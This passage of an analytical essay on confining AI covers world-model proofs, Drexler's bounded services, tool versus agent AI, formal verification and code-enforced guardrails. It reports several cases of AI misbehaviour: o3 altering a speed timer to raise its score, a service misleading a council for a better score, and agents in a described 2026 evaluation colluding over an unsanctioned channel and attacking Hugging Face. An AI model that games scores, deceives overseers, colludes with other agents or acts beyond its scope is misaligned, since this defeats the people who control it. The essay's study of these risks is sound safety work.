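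Reported success rates are still higher in factories. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. At that rate, a robot fails on one part in 25. A factory can put a person or another machine at the end of the line to catch those parts, but a robot would save a household little work if someone had to check every glass it handled.

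Floridi's forecast has therefore been accurate so far about what people can buy, but it looks weaker as an account of what machines can learn to do. Physical Intelligence did not envelop any of the test homes, and the robot's remaining faults are mostly failures of skill. Floridi's own trade-off between capability and enveloping allows for this.

### Why a system might learn to learn

Astra and π0.5 both coped with places that weren't in their training, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell. A speculative argument from alignment research gives a reason to expect this, even from systems trained in narrow domains.

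If developers train one network on a thousand games with different rules, the network could store separate tricks for each game, along with a way of recognising which game it is playing. This takes more memory as the number of games grows. The network needs less memory if it learns the method that good play shares across all the games, which is to work out the rules, predict what each action will lead to, and choose the action with the best predicted result. A network that had learned this could probably play a new game, unlike a thousand specialist networks with a dispatcher that picks which one plays.

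The argument borrows from the researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that most details of a physical system have no effect at a distance, and that any efficient learner will keep the few summaries that do. For example, a person by the door of a room can learn almost everything that matters about its trillions of moving molecules from the temperature. On this view, choosing actions for their predicted results would be the natural summary of many different skills.

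A single domain can have the same effect as many games if it is deep enough. Mathematicians start from a few axioms, but they don't go back to them each time they use the cosine function. They treat it as an object with its own properties, and they do the same with objects built from it. Each level has its own rules, and a learner cannot know in advance how many levels there are. So a system that only proves theorems might still need the general ability to model unfamiliar surroundings and plan in them. If so, the capability claim fails even for some systems that never leave their narrow domain.

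Part of the argument favours confinement, because learners acquire only what their task requires. Researchers examined a network trained on CoinRun, a platform game whose levels change but whose rules do not, and could make sense of its detectors for coins and enemies in only one layer. The network had apparently learned tricks for that game and little else. The agents that played hide-and-seek also transferred their skills poorly. An AI trained in a warehouse with fixed rules should likewise become a specialist, as long as the work stays simple.

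Critics ask why a program trained only on arithmetic should become good at anything else. Supporters reply that they mean powerful theorem-provers, not calculators. A more serious objection is that the ability to model any surroundings does not determine which surroundings a system cares about. A theorem-prover that could plan in the physical world might have no goal there. It is also unclear how much a bag of tricks would strain a network's capacity. Large networks have a great deal of memory, and Othello-GPT seems to use many local rules even for one simple board.

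Astra learned hidden games faster than people did, which fits the argument well. But this result cannot confirm the argument as long as nobody outside OpenAI knows how many games Astra practised on, or whether it would have learned the same skill from mathematics alone.

### What a capable agent must have learned

Jonathan Richens and his colleagues at Google DeepMind make a narrower point much more rigorously in *General agents contain world models*. They ask how much an observer can infer about an environment from the choices a capable agent makes in it.

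The environment is modeled as a controlled Markov process with a finite set of states and at least two actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and they never change. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other.

A simple goal in this setting is to bring about some state or action immediately, at the next step, or eventually. Simple goals can form a chain that the agent must complete in order, and the length of the chain is called its depth. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

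Richens and colleagues assume that the agent is fairly competent, but nothing about how it works inside. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 90% as often as the best possible agent.

The warehouse robot can illustrate how its choices reveal a world model. Suppose its wheels sometimes slip on a dusty cell, so that the command "forward" works there with probability 0.9. An investigator who does not know this number gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

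- turn left first, then go forward from that cell 100 times and succeed on at most k of them;
- turn right first, then do the same and succeed on more than k of them.

The robot cannot stop its wheels from slipping, so it can only pick the likelier alternative, and its first turn shows which one it picked. When k is 50, a good robot turns right, because more than 50 successes are almost certain. When k is 99, it turns left. A perfect robot switches from right to left at k = 90, so the investigator learns that the probability of success is 0.9, even if that number appears nowhere in the robot's software. By repeating this for every cell and command, the investigator can reconstruct the whole environment from the robot's choices.

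A less than perfect robot may switch at the wrong point, but not far from the right one. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The chain has depth 201, with one step for the first turn and two for each attempt. With δ at 0.1, the error is at most about 0.032, and multiplying the depth by four roughly halves that limit. Even if the robot achieves its goals only a tenth as often as a perfect one, the error at depth 201 is at most about 0.095. An agent that can pursue very long chains of goals must therefore have learned an accurate model, even if it often fails.

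The guarantee is weak for rare events. If a shelf tips over once in a thousand lifts, the same formula allows an error of about 0.0033, more than three times the true probability. A competent robot may know the everyday behaviour of its warehouse very well but have learned nothing about tipping shelves.

The result also doesn't hold for agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is guaranteed to be optimal only for immediate goals, nobody can recover a useful model from its choices. Designers who wanted a system without a world model could try to build such an agent, but it would be little use for clearing a packing area, because the robot has to drive to a shelf before it can lift it.

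Real agents often choose partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, by Santiago Cifuentes, extends the original proof to both conditions. Random choices make the world model harder, but not impossible, to recover. For such agents, δ must be below one half, and in the warehouse example the largest possible error rises from about 0.032 to about 0.054. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original proof required, since goals with two alternatives are enough.

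Neither proof covers what Astra did. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* describes a generalist as an agent that does well on average across many environments and tasks. Richens and Cifuentes vary the tasks but keep the environment the same. Their robot must have learned how its own warehouse behaves, but its model may be useless in another warehouse. The proofs don't estimate how quickly it could learn a new warehouse.

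They also leave open whether an agent has any aims of its own. People give the robot each goal, and without a goal it does nothing that would reveal a preference. A system can have an excellent model of its surroundings and use it only to carry out instructions.

The result assumes that every state can be reached from every other, and this limitation matters for safety. The assumption holds in a game with a restart button, but it fails in a real warehouse, where no series of commands lets a robot undo crushing somebody's foot.

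## Drexler's proposal to divide AI into bounded services

The most capable AI systems can now work outside the domains people prepare for them. GPT-6 Astra, for example, learned games that nobody had described to it. People would therefore have to choose to confine such systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019), an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposes a way to do this without giving up much. People would build a large collection of services, each with a limited task, instead of one agent that can do everything. He calls this comprehensive AI services.

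Drexler expects services to become superhuman, so he does not hold the capability claim. He argues that a collection of these services could do whatever a general agent could. If he is right, people would give up little by confining AI, and would have less reason to abandon confinement.

### Limited tasks, unlimited knowledge

Drexler's favourite example is a translation service, which takes in a text and returns it in another language. To translate very well, the service may need to know psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, and Drexler sees no harm in that. He would limit its task, computing resources and time, but not its knowledge. He narrows the service's task and leaves its surroundings alone, unlike Floridi's engineers, who make a machine's surroundings uniform.

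Drexler argues that even a very knowledgeable system can be expected to stick to a bounded task. Many writers on AI risk expect capable systems to seek resources and resist being switched off, because both help with almost any ambitious goal. Drexler replies that this applies mainly to goals that reach far into the future. A translation system given two seconds and a fixed share of a computer gains nothing by acquiring a second computer next week. He also argues that strong optimisation keeps a system on its task, because developers who select for speed and quality will discard versions that spend effort on anything else.

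That last step assumes that the score measures the task. When o3 altered the timer that measured its program's speed, it was trying to raise its score rather than make the program faster, and selection for high scores would have kept that behaviour. Limits on time and resources don't stop a service from cheating, though they still reduce the damage it can do.

### How the collection becomes general

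Drexler separates doing a task from learning to do it. A translation system doesn't need to be able to build other translation systems. Other services can interpret a customer's request, ask questions, suggest ways to meet the request, build and test a system, monitor it in use and upgrade it. Developing a new service is therefore also a service, made up of limited tasks.

Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a map and each service as a tile that covers part of it. When a task falls in a gap between tiles, the development services build a new tile. The first customer has to wait for this work and pay for it, but later customers do not. The collection can keep growing until it covers any task people want done, though no single service covers the whole map.

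Companies already divide work roughly as Drexler proposes. No employee knows all of organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations, and people can learn these subjects separately because little in one depends on the others. Drexler also cites a 2017 translation network that contained thousands of small "expert" networks. A managing component picked a few experts for each fragment of a sentence, and the experts came to specialise during training without anyone assigning their subjects. But these experts are parts of one model, and nobody can inspect their work separately or withdraw one from service, so this kind of specialisation provides little of the control he wants.

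### A bridge in separate services

Drexler describes engineering design as a chain of services with people at several points. A town that wants a bridge could use such a chain as follows:

| Stage | What the services do | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Ask what the bridge must carry, how tall the ships are and what the town can spend | The council states the purpose |
| Specification | Turn the answers into loads, clearances and cost limits | Engineers correct and sign the specification |
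| Search | Generate designs, simulate them and score them | Nothing, unless no design is acceptable |
| Criticism | Look for faults and predict what residents will dislike | Engineers decide which objections matter |
| Choice | Present a few designs with their costs and risks | The council picks one, asks for more or gives up |
| Construction | Order materials and direct machines | An inspector approves each stage and the opening |
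| Use | Watch for cracks and movement | The town orders repairs, and developers decide on upgrades |

Suppose the critics point out that the river may wash away the sand around the piers, and no existing service can predict this for that kind of river. A development service gathers measurements from similar rivers, trains a predictor, tests it on bridges whose history engineers know, and hands it over. The predictor takes data about a river and returns a depth of sand, and it has no part in choosing the bridge.

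Drexler regards the human decisions as part of the work, because a design that ignores what the client wants is a bad design. This argument is persuasive for the first two stages but weaker for the choice stage. The council has the final say, but the search may use the scoring rule to reject 100,000 designs and show the council only four. Much of the human control therefore depends on the specification, and a specification can be incomplete, as when the warehouse robot's designers left out the fire door.

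Drexler has a good answer to one danger at this stage, that the service will manipulate the council. Suppose bridge design A would be worth $10 million to the town and design B $6 million, and the council would accept A with a probability of 30% and B with a probability of 80%. If developers score the service on the results it brings about, recommending A is worth 0.3 × 10 = $3 million and recommending B is worth 0.8 × 6 = $4.8 million, so the service scores higher by recommending the worse bridge. It would score higher still, at $9 million, by writing a misleading report that raised A's chance of acceptance to 90%.

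Drexler would score the advice on its expected value *if the council follows it*. A then scores 10 and B scores 6, however likely the council is to accept either, so misleading the council doesn't raise the score. But he admits that competition can bring back the incentive to mislead. If towns buy the service whose reports please them most, developers who sell pleasing reports will prosper.

### Specialised and general systems

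The bridge services would be easier to control than a general agent if specialised systems are safer, and Carlsmith thinks they often are. A system that is skilled at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion or military strategy, has fewer ways to seize power and is easier to predict. It might be just as useful as a general agent for curing cancer. Developers can also optimise it harder for its one function, much as the best separate torch and camera are better than the ones in a phone.

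People carry the phone anyway, because one device is cheaper and more convenient than several. Carlsmith makes the same point about AI with his examples of the redesigned factory and the personal assistant. He adds that narrow skills can be dangerous on their own. A system good only at breaking into computers and copying itself could spread very widely, and one good only at biology could design a virus.

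The cost of building many systems may matter most. Let G be the cost of a general model, a the cost of adapting it to one task, and s the cost of building a specialised system from scratch. The general route is cheaper for n tasks when

G + n·a < n·s, or n > G / (s − a)

If, to use invented figures, a general model costs $1 billion to build (G) and $100,000 to adapt to each task (a), while a specialized system costs $2 million per task (s), the general route is cheaper in total for 527 or more tasks. Once somebody has paid for the general model, a customer with a single task compares only the $100,000 for adapting it with the $2 million for a specialized system.

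It may be impossible to build a bounded service for some tasks. The researcher Richard Ngo, whose work Carlsmith draws on, distinguishes two ways of making AI capable. In the task-based approach, developers train a system on each task it will perform. In the generalisation-based approach, they train it on broad experience so that it can learn new tasks with little or no further practice. Humans got their abilities in the second way, since evolution never selected people for tasks such as running a company.

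Training a specialised system from the start suits chess, where a program can play millions of games, and it fits Drexler's proposal for separate, bounded services. It works badly for running a company or planning a railway network, because each attempt takes years and there are few good records to learn from. Developers who want to automate such work may have to start with a general system and specialise it afterwards. Carlsmith saw GPT-3 as an early example, because OpenAI trained it to predict all kinds of text before adapting it to programming.

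This affects the safety argument, because a system first trained for general use may keep abilities that its current task doesn't require. For example, a language model adapted to predict rivers may still be able to write a phishing e-mail, which a model trained only on rivers cannot do.

### Tools that act

Drexler's plan also depends on people wanting advice from their most capable systems more than they want action. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen disputes this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. In his terms, a tool AI only computes outputs such as predictions and classifications, and people approve and carry out every action, while an agent AI acts on its own.

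Part of Gwern's case is economic. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Gwern says that people want to get to their destination without driving, rather than get good advice about which route to drive. A tool leaves its owner to do the rest of the work, and a company whose staff approve every step will be slower than one whose staff don't.

He also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because learning and thinking involve choices too, such as which data to collect, which line of reasoning to continue and when to stop. A system that learns to make those choices well should overtake one that processes whatever people give it. For example, a programming agent that can run a program and read the error message finds faults that it would miss by reading the code.

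Gwern concedes that law and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to persist. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are deliberately making their systems more agentic because users want this.

Drexler can accept much of this. His services include agents, as long as each has a stable and limited task, and he agrees that the need for speed will push people to hand decisions to AI in missile guidance and financial trading. But he thinks strategy is different, because a government or a board has time to deliberate, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. Leaders would gain little speed by giving up the final choice, and they would lose authority, which they rarely give up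 willingly.

This argument is convincing for presidents and chief executives, but they are a small part of the economy. Most decisions fall between guiding a missile and setting national strategy. A manager who approves 200 purchases a day has good reason to let an agent approve the routine ones, then most of the others. The limit on time has also loosened. Agents can now complete some programming tasks that take a skilled person many hours, so someone who sees only the finished work misses many of the decisions made along the way.

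Drexler accepts that people could still build dangerous agents in a world of AI services. He says there is "no bright line" between services and agents, and that advanced services would make general agents easier to build. Because so many people want such agents, he thinks somebody will probably build one unless others actively prevent it. The forum comment *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* fairly points out in his defence that this danger isn't specific to tools, because if developers learned to build safe general systems, others could probably use the same methods to build unsafe ones. The danger still means that somebody has to enforce the confinement.

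### General models in narrow roles

By 2026, practice matched about half of Drexler's forecast. Waymo's driving software is close to a service in his sense, since each trip is a limited task and the car does not develop its own software. Language model developers also mostly keep development separate from use, as he expected. A model usually doesn't change its own network while it works for a customer, and the company trains and tests the next version separately.

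Drexler was wrong to expect AI to be divided into separate services. In 2019 he found it hard to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalise across the full range of human knowledge. Seven years later, the same models translate letters, repair programs, explain contracts and play unfamiliar games. People now often use general models even for translation, which was his example of a separate service.

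Many customers nevertheless use these models in narrow roles. A shop might have one answer questions about deliveries. The shop's instructions restrict it to this subject, and the harness lets it look up orders but not issue refunds. From outside, the shop's assistant looks like one of Drexler's tiles.

The shop has limited only what its assistant is allowed to do, whereas Drexler suggests several ways to limit what a system can do at all, such as training it on a focused set of material or compressing it into a smaller model with room for less information. The shop's owner can add a tool or change the instructions in an afternoon, and the same assistant can then write software or negotiate with suppliers. For the river predictor to take on other work, developers would have to build something new.

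Giving a model a narrow role may not limit its behaviour to that role, since training that teaches it to cheat on programming tasks can affect how it behaves elsewhere. Services that are trained separately would be less exposed to this problem. When thousands of roles share one model, they also share its faults, so one copy checking another's work is a poor substitute for the independent critics in Drexler's plan.

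### When bounded parts form an unbounded whole

Services that each keep to their task might still pursue a goal together that none of them has individually. Carlsmith imagines a company that uses four AI systems to do its chief executive's job. One proposes plans, a second predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of people would call them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. None of them has the goal of making the company rich, but together they plan and act towards it. A person could do one of the four jobs as a check, but Carlsmith notes that this makes no difference if the person's work does not really constrain the other systems.

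The designers in his example meant to build a planner, but Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, is more concerned with combinations that nobody planned. He accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. But systems change the environment they were specified for, and can do so without malfunctioning. In his example, software sends more police to a district, they record more crime there, and the software uses those records to send still more police. The loop can keep escalating even if officers record crime accurately wherever they go.

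The town's bridge could start a similar loop. Suppose one service forecasts traffic and another designs roads with 20% more capacity than present traffic needs. The new road makes driving easier, so people drive more and fill it. The forecasting service correctly reports that the road is full, so the design service correctly adds another 20%. After five rounds, the town has 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, times its original road capacity. Each task was limited and the council approved each road, but nobody decided that the town should be built around cars.

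Carlsmith's scheme of acceptable inputs helps locate the gap. Suppose engineers have shown that the designer behaves well on a set of inputs X₁ and the forecaster on a set X₂. Before joining the two, they also have to show that the forecaster's inputs will stay in X₂ whatever the designer does to the town, and that the forecaster's reports will stay in X₁. They can't establish either of these by testing each service separately.

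Großmann argues that "alignment does not compose": agents that are each aligned may not be aligned as a group. He cites an experiment in which groups of models trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic sets for Claude did better at business goals than single models but worse by ethical criteria. In other work, just changing the order in which agents spoke altered the group's decision. He acknowledges that none of these studies began with agents known to be perfectly aligned, so they cannot prove that such agents can form a misaligned group. They do show that ordinary safety training is not enough to make a group behave well.

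Dividing up work can also hide its purpose. Großmann cites research in which individually safe answers together provide harmful information. A customer who wanted a weapon could order it from Drexler's services as separate, harmless-looking parts, and a service with information about only one part would have no grounds for refusing.

Drexler foresaw part of the objection. He says coupled services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and calls for research on the conditions that prevent this. His main answer is that the services remain separate. A client can use one service to evaluate another's proposal, assign some services to criticize the designs of others, and control which services communicate. He thinks developers can readily avoid collusion because a fixed function cannot negotiate with other services.

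In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Großmann quotes one agent that noted the attack was outside the intended scope but continued, reasoning that the task was impossible and citing "peers doing it".

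The incident is evidence against assuming that AI systems will stay separate by default. It is weaker evidence against Drexler's design, because these agents could adapt to one another and had found a way to communicate, both of which he would have prevented. It also suggests that a leading developer had not managed to build the separation Drexler's plan requires.

The best answer to the road loop is probably to limit the whole collection of services as well as each service. The council could set a total road budget for ten years, require a fresh vote before any service acts on another's results, and pay a separate team to study the town as a whole. Großmann would reply that this moves the problem up a level, since the town also interacts with its neighbours. He is right that no level is final. But engineers regularly build safe aircraft from parts that are safe only under stated conditions,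 by checking how the parts affect one another. Aligned parts don't automatically make an aligned whole, but people may still be able to build one with effort, at least where they can list the interactions. That is harder to do for a town's roads than for an aircraft, and much harder for an economy full of agents.

### Whether institutions will hold the limits

Somebody has to set those budgets and keep to them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are fairly confident that people will. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society only as fast as organisations can adapt, rather than as fast as research advances. Factory owners needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to rearrange their buildings and their work. They expect hospitals, banks and courts to adopt AI slowly too, particularly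 where mistakes are dangerous, which would give people time to learn what to restrict.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, which is what people allow it to change in the world. A very capable system can have little power if its owners audit it, limit its permissions and install mechanisms that cut it off. They expect owners to do so out of self-interest, because a business has little use for a system that nobody can control. They point to self-driving cars, where companies with poor safety records dropped out and Waymo survived. With such controls in place, much human work would consist of specifying and supervising what AI does.

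Großmann agrees that people and institutions stand between AI and its effects, but replies that institutions change too. Many rely on ordinary actions taking effort. A planning office can read every objection to a bridge because each one takes somebody an evening to write. If agents write 50,000 objections overnight, the office may have to use an agent to read them, and a human check disappears without anyone deciding to remove it. Competition can also remove human checks. Once one contractor lets agents approve purchases, a rival that still checks each one by hand has higher costs.

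The driverless taxis support both sides, since regulators kept Waymo to approved areas but repeatedly let it expand those areas. Such institutions control how fast a domain grows, which is valuable, but they seldom stop it from growing.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest where an official must give permission before something can be used, as with taxis, medicines and bridges. An inspector can refuse to open a bridge, and everyone can see whether cars are driving over it anyway. Their case is weakest for software whose limits a customer can remove without anyone's permission. A programmer tired of approving an agent's commands one at a time can change a setting to let it run them all, without any inspector knowing.

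## Writing the domain down: formal specifications and guarantees

An inspector can enforce a limit only if somebody has stated it precisely enough to check. For a machine as simple as the imaginary warehouse robot, engineers can also prove that no sequence of commands causes damage. Some researchers want similar proofs for far more capable systems. If such a proof holds, the safety claim is true, and the remaining dispute is about what the proof assumes and what it leaves out.

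### A model, a specification and a verifier

The best-known version of the idea is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues. Their approach has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that people will accept;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes.

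In this approach, the world model is a separate object that people can read and correct, unlike Othello-GPT's, which researchers had to extract from a network.

The resulting guarantee is that if the surroundings behave as the model describes, the probability of breaking the specification is at most some stated number. *Safeguarded AI* (Nora Ammann, 2026) gives an example of a specification that limits the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing.

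Many such proofs use a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a robot works near the edge of a loading dock. In the world model, each command moves it one cell away from the edge with probability 0.9, but the floor is slippery, and with probability 0.1 it slides one cell towards the edge. The job ends when the robot is 20 cells away. If d is its distance from the edge, this function is a certificate:

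B(d) = (1/9)^d

B equals 1 at the edge. One line of arithmetic shows that its average value stays the same from one command to the next:

0.1 × (1/9)^(d−1) + 0.9 × (1/9)^(d+1) = (1/9)^d

A quantity that is never negative and does not rise on average reaches 1 with a probability no greater than its starting value. A robot that starts five cells from the edge therefore falls off with probability at most (1/9)^5, or about 0.000017, and proving this does not require listing the paths it might take.

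No engineer could write down such a function by hand for a neural network that controls a power grid. Ammann proposes having AI search for certificates and a small trusted program check them. People don't have to trust the AI that searches for them, because a false certificate fails the check.

### Britain's programme and its change of direction

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, set out to build all this in a £59 million programme running from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, one group of researchers would define the languages for world models, specifications and proofs. Another would receive £18 million to develop AI that could use them. A third would apply the resulting "gatekeeper AI" to energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. The organisers hoped these demonstrations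 would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through such gatekeepers.

ARIA cancelled the £18 million project in late 2025. Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He now expected AI companies to develop many of the necessary abilities anyway, and thought it more likely than not that he would select no team. ARIA redirected the money to the mathematical tools.

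Ammann, who has since become director, gives as a second reason that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on using AI to write software that comes with a proof, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly communicate over the internet.

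In May 2026 ARIA invited proposals for this work. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an article about the call, puts the budget at £20 million. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* lists £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds software, and £2 million to £3 million for a team that attacks that software. The builders work in eight-week cycles and face an attack in each one. ARIA now accepts applications on a rolling basis, and its programme page does not yet name the teams from the first round.

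The new aim is more modest and has a better record. About a decade ago, a US military research programme called HACMS built formally verified software, and Ammann notes that its verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter. A verified firewall protects a water company from intruders, but it does not restrict what the AI that wrote it does elsewhere. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, broadly supports verified tools but denies that they can replace work on AI safety.

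ARIA stopped before testing the original plan, so it has not shown that the plan fails. But Ammann's second reason counts against the confinement claim, because a gatekeeper protects people only if developers use it.

### Turning a company's rules into code

Software companies can already enforce some rules on AI agents without a model of the physical world. Suppose an airline's agent must never cancel a flight that a passenger has already taken. The company can put this rule in the agent's instructions, or have ordinary code look up the flight and refuse the cancellation. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) calls the second method a symbolic guardrail. It works regardless of how the model reasons, because the model can cancel flights only through that code.

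This requires a precise rule, and researchers who test agents rarely supply one. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents. Of these, 61% had no safety rules for the agents, and another 24% had only vague goals, such as refusing "unsafe" requests. Five had checkable rules that applied across all their tasks, and all five tested agents with narrow jobs. This supports part of the case for confinement, since it is easier to write rules for an agent that only handles airline bookings than for one with a broader job.

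They then examined the rules for three such jobs: an airline agent, a voice assistant in a car, and an assistant for medical records. Of 126 relevant requirements, code could enforce 93, or 74%. For 88 of these, simple measures were enough, such as checking that the ticket belongs to the customer or showing a fixed confirmation message. The other five needed code that tracks the order of events or the flow of information.

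The next table shows how often agents broke an enforceable rule when it appeared only in their instructions, and how often they completed their tasks with and without the guardrails.

| Job and model | Tasks with a violation, no guardrails | Success without guardrails | Success with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
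| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With guardrails, violations of these rules fell to zero because the code rejects every command that breaks one. More surprisingly, the agents also became more useful. A blocked agent receives a message explaining what was wrong and can try something else instead of finishing with a bad result. The improvements are statistically clear for the car and medical assistants, but not for the airline agent, because it was tested on only 50 tasks. GPT-5's gain there was one additional success.

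A violation rate of zero means only that the agent broke none of the rules that somebody wrote and coded. Hong and colleagues had no human policy for the medical assistant, so they used language models to write one. They coded 23 of its 34 enforceable rules and left out the other 11, mostly because those required medical expertise. They also could not enforce requirements about tone, invented facts or common sense. One airline rule forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code could enforce a stricter version, in which the customer must type the word "compensation", but then the agent could not offer any to a passenger who writes "I want my money back".

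Rules that check one action at a time can also fail when actions are combined. If refunds above $50 need approval, an agent could pay $120 as three refunds of $40, and each would pass a check on single refunds. The company can limit the daily total instead, but someone has to anticipate the problem first.

### A design domain for language-model agents

A rule that is right in one situation can be wrong in another, so a guarantee also has to define where it applies. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, adapt the operational design domain from driverless vehicles to agents that run on language models. Their version covers physical conditions, sensors and the time of day, as well as who has authority over the agent and which social rules, such as privacy, apply.

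One approach divides safety into three contracts. In each, a layer of software guarantees a result with a stated probability if its assumptions hold. For example, a carer might ask a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, bring water to anyone who needs it, and not disturb people who are resting.

- The user layer checks the robot's plan against the request and the rules before the robot looks at its surroundings. It rejects a route through a bathroom with the cameras on.
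- The operational layer uses the sensors to decide whether the present situation lies inside the domain. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and limits the robot's speed in a badly lit corridor.
- The functional layer controls the movements themselves. It limits the force of the arm and stops the robot if a resident steps into the corridor.

Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. If the three guarantees hold with probabilities p_U, p_O and p_F, then

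P(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2

If each layer succeeds with probability 0.99, the robot is safe with probability at least 0.97, even if the layers' failures are related. If engineers can measure the probability that each layer succeeds when the earlier ones have, they can multiply those probabilities to get an exact figure.

Bensalem and colleagues also give a tighter bound, which adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together. This is not a valid lower bound when all three layers can fail at once. Suppose they fail together 1% of the time and never fail otherwise. The robot is then safe with probability 0.99, but the formula gives 0.97 + 3 × 0.01 = 1. This case is realistic because several layers may run on the same language model and share its faults. Subtracting the probability that all three fail together corrects the formula.

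Their main argument is that no single layer can be enough, because the necessary information arrives at different times. For example, nobody can check for a person in the corridor before the robot has looked. The argument is correct, but partly as a matter of definition, since they would count a single program that makes the three checks in turn as three layers.

The probabilities are also hard to obtain. A language model's steps depend on what came before, so engineers cannot treat them as independent trials. They also have to measure the probabilities again whenever the model changes. Bensalem and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with gradual changes in the surroundings and agents that mislead one another.

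### How much the domain assumption costs

In their scheme, leaving the domain cancels every guarantee that depends on it. A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that in any hour inside its domain, an agent does something unsafe with probability at most 0.0001. It spends 1% of its time outside, where nothing is guaranteed, so the bound has to allow for a probability of 1 there. For an hour chosen at random, the probability is at most

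0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010099

Over 10,000 hours, this allows for about one unsafe hour inside the domain and 100 outside. About 99% of the bound therefore comes from the assumption about the domain, and better engineering inside it hardly helps:

| Change | New bound |
|---|---|
| The agent is ten times safer inside the domain | 0.0100099 |
| It spends half as much time outside | 0.0050995 |
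| It stops safely in 99% of the hours outside | 0.000199 |

The bound is a worst case rather than a prediction. Outside its domain, an agent may still behave well, as a Waymo car does at most dark traffic lights, but nobody has proved that it will.

The option in the last row looks like the best use of effort, but it depends on the agent noticing that it has left the domain and on stopping being harmless. Stopping was not harmless in the San Francisco blackout.

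Even the figure for inside the domain takes work to establish. Engineers would need about 30,000 independent hours without an unsafe event to support a limit of 0.0001 with 95% confidence, according to the formula that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use for inspecting simulated runs.

The 1% is the weakest number, because it comes from past use and the agent can change it. If a programming agent learns to reach files outside its project because doing so improves its score, it will spend more time outside. The time an optimiser spends outside its domain therefore depends partly on its objective, so engineers can't treat it as a fixed background rate.

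### Making the surroundings more dependable

People could adapt the agent's environment instead of the agent. Ding and Wang (2026) argue in *Grounded Scaling* that agents need what they call deterministic environments. A deterministic website gives the same answer to the same query, ranks results by relevance without shuffling them, lets the agent check each answer independently, and responds within a declared time. Most websites don't meet these conditions, because their owners designed them for people, who tolerate personalised results and slow pages.

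Ding and Wang conclude that redesigning environments will achieve more than making models tougher, because the chance of failure grows with the number of steps. If the environment responds correctly at each step with probability δ, and the steps are independent, an agent completes k steps with probability δ^k. Their example is an agent that finds suppliers, compares them, asks about changes to the product, negotiates, pays and confirms delivery. It completes all six steps 53% of the time if δ is 0.9, but only 26% if δ is 0.8.

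The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on its assumptions. If the agent can detect a failed step and retry it once, with an independent chance of success, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole task 94%. Ding and Wang reply that time, cost and request limits allow few retries. That is a fair reply for payments, but less so for searches. Failures may also cluster, as they acknowledge. If the agent fails every step in one session out of ten and no steps in the others, δ still averages 0.9, but the agent completes 90% of its tasks.

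The formula gives the model and the environment equal weight. If the agent performs each step correctly with probability a, it completes the task with probability (aδ)^k, so raising a helps exactly as much as raising δ by the same proportion. METR's comparisons of models on the same programming tasks show how much better models can lengthen the work an agent completes, even when its environment doesn't improve.

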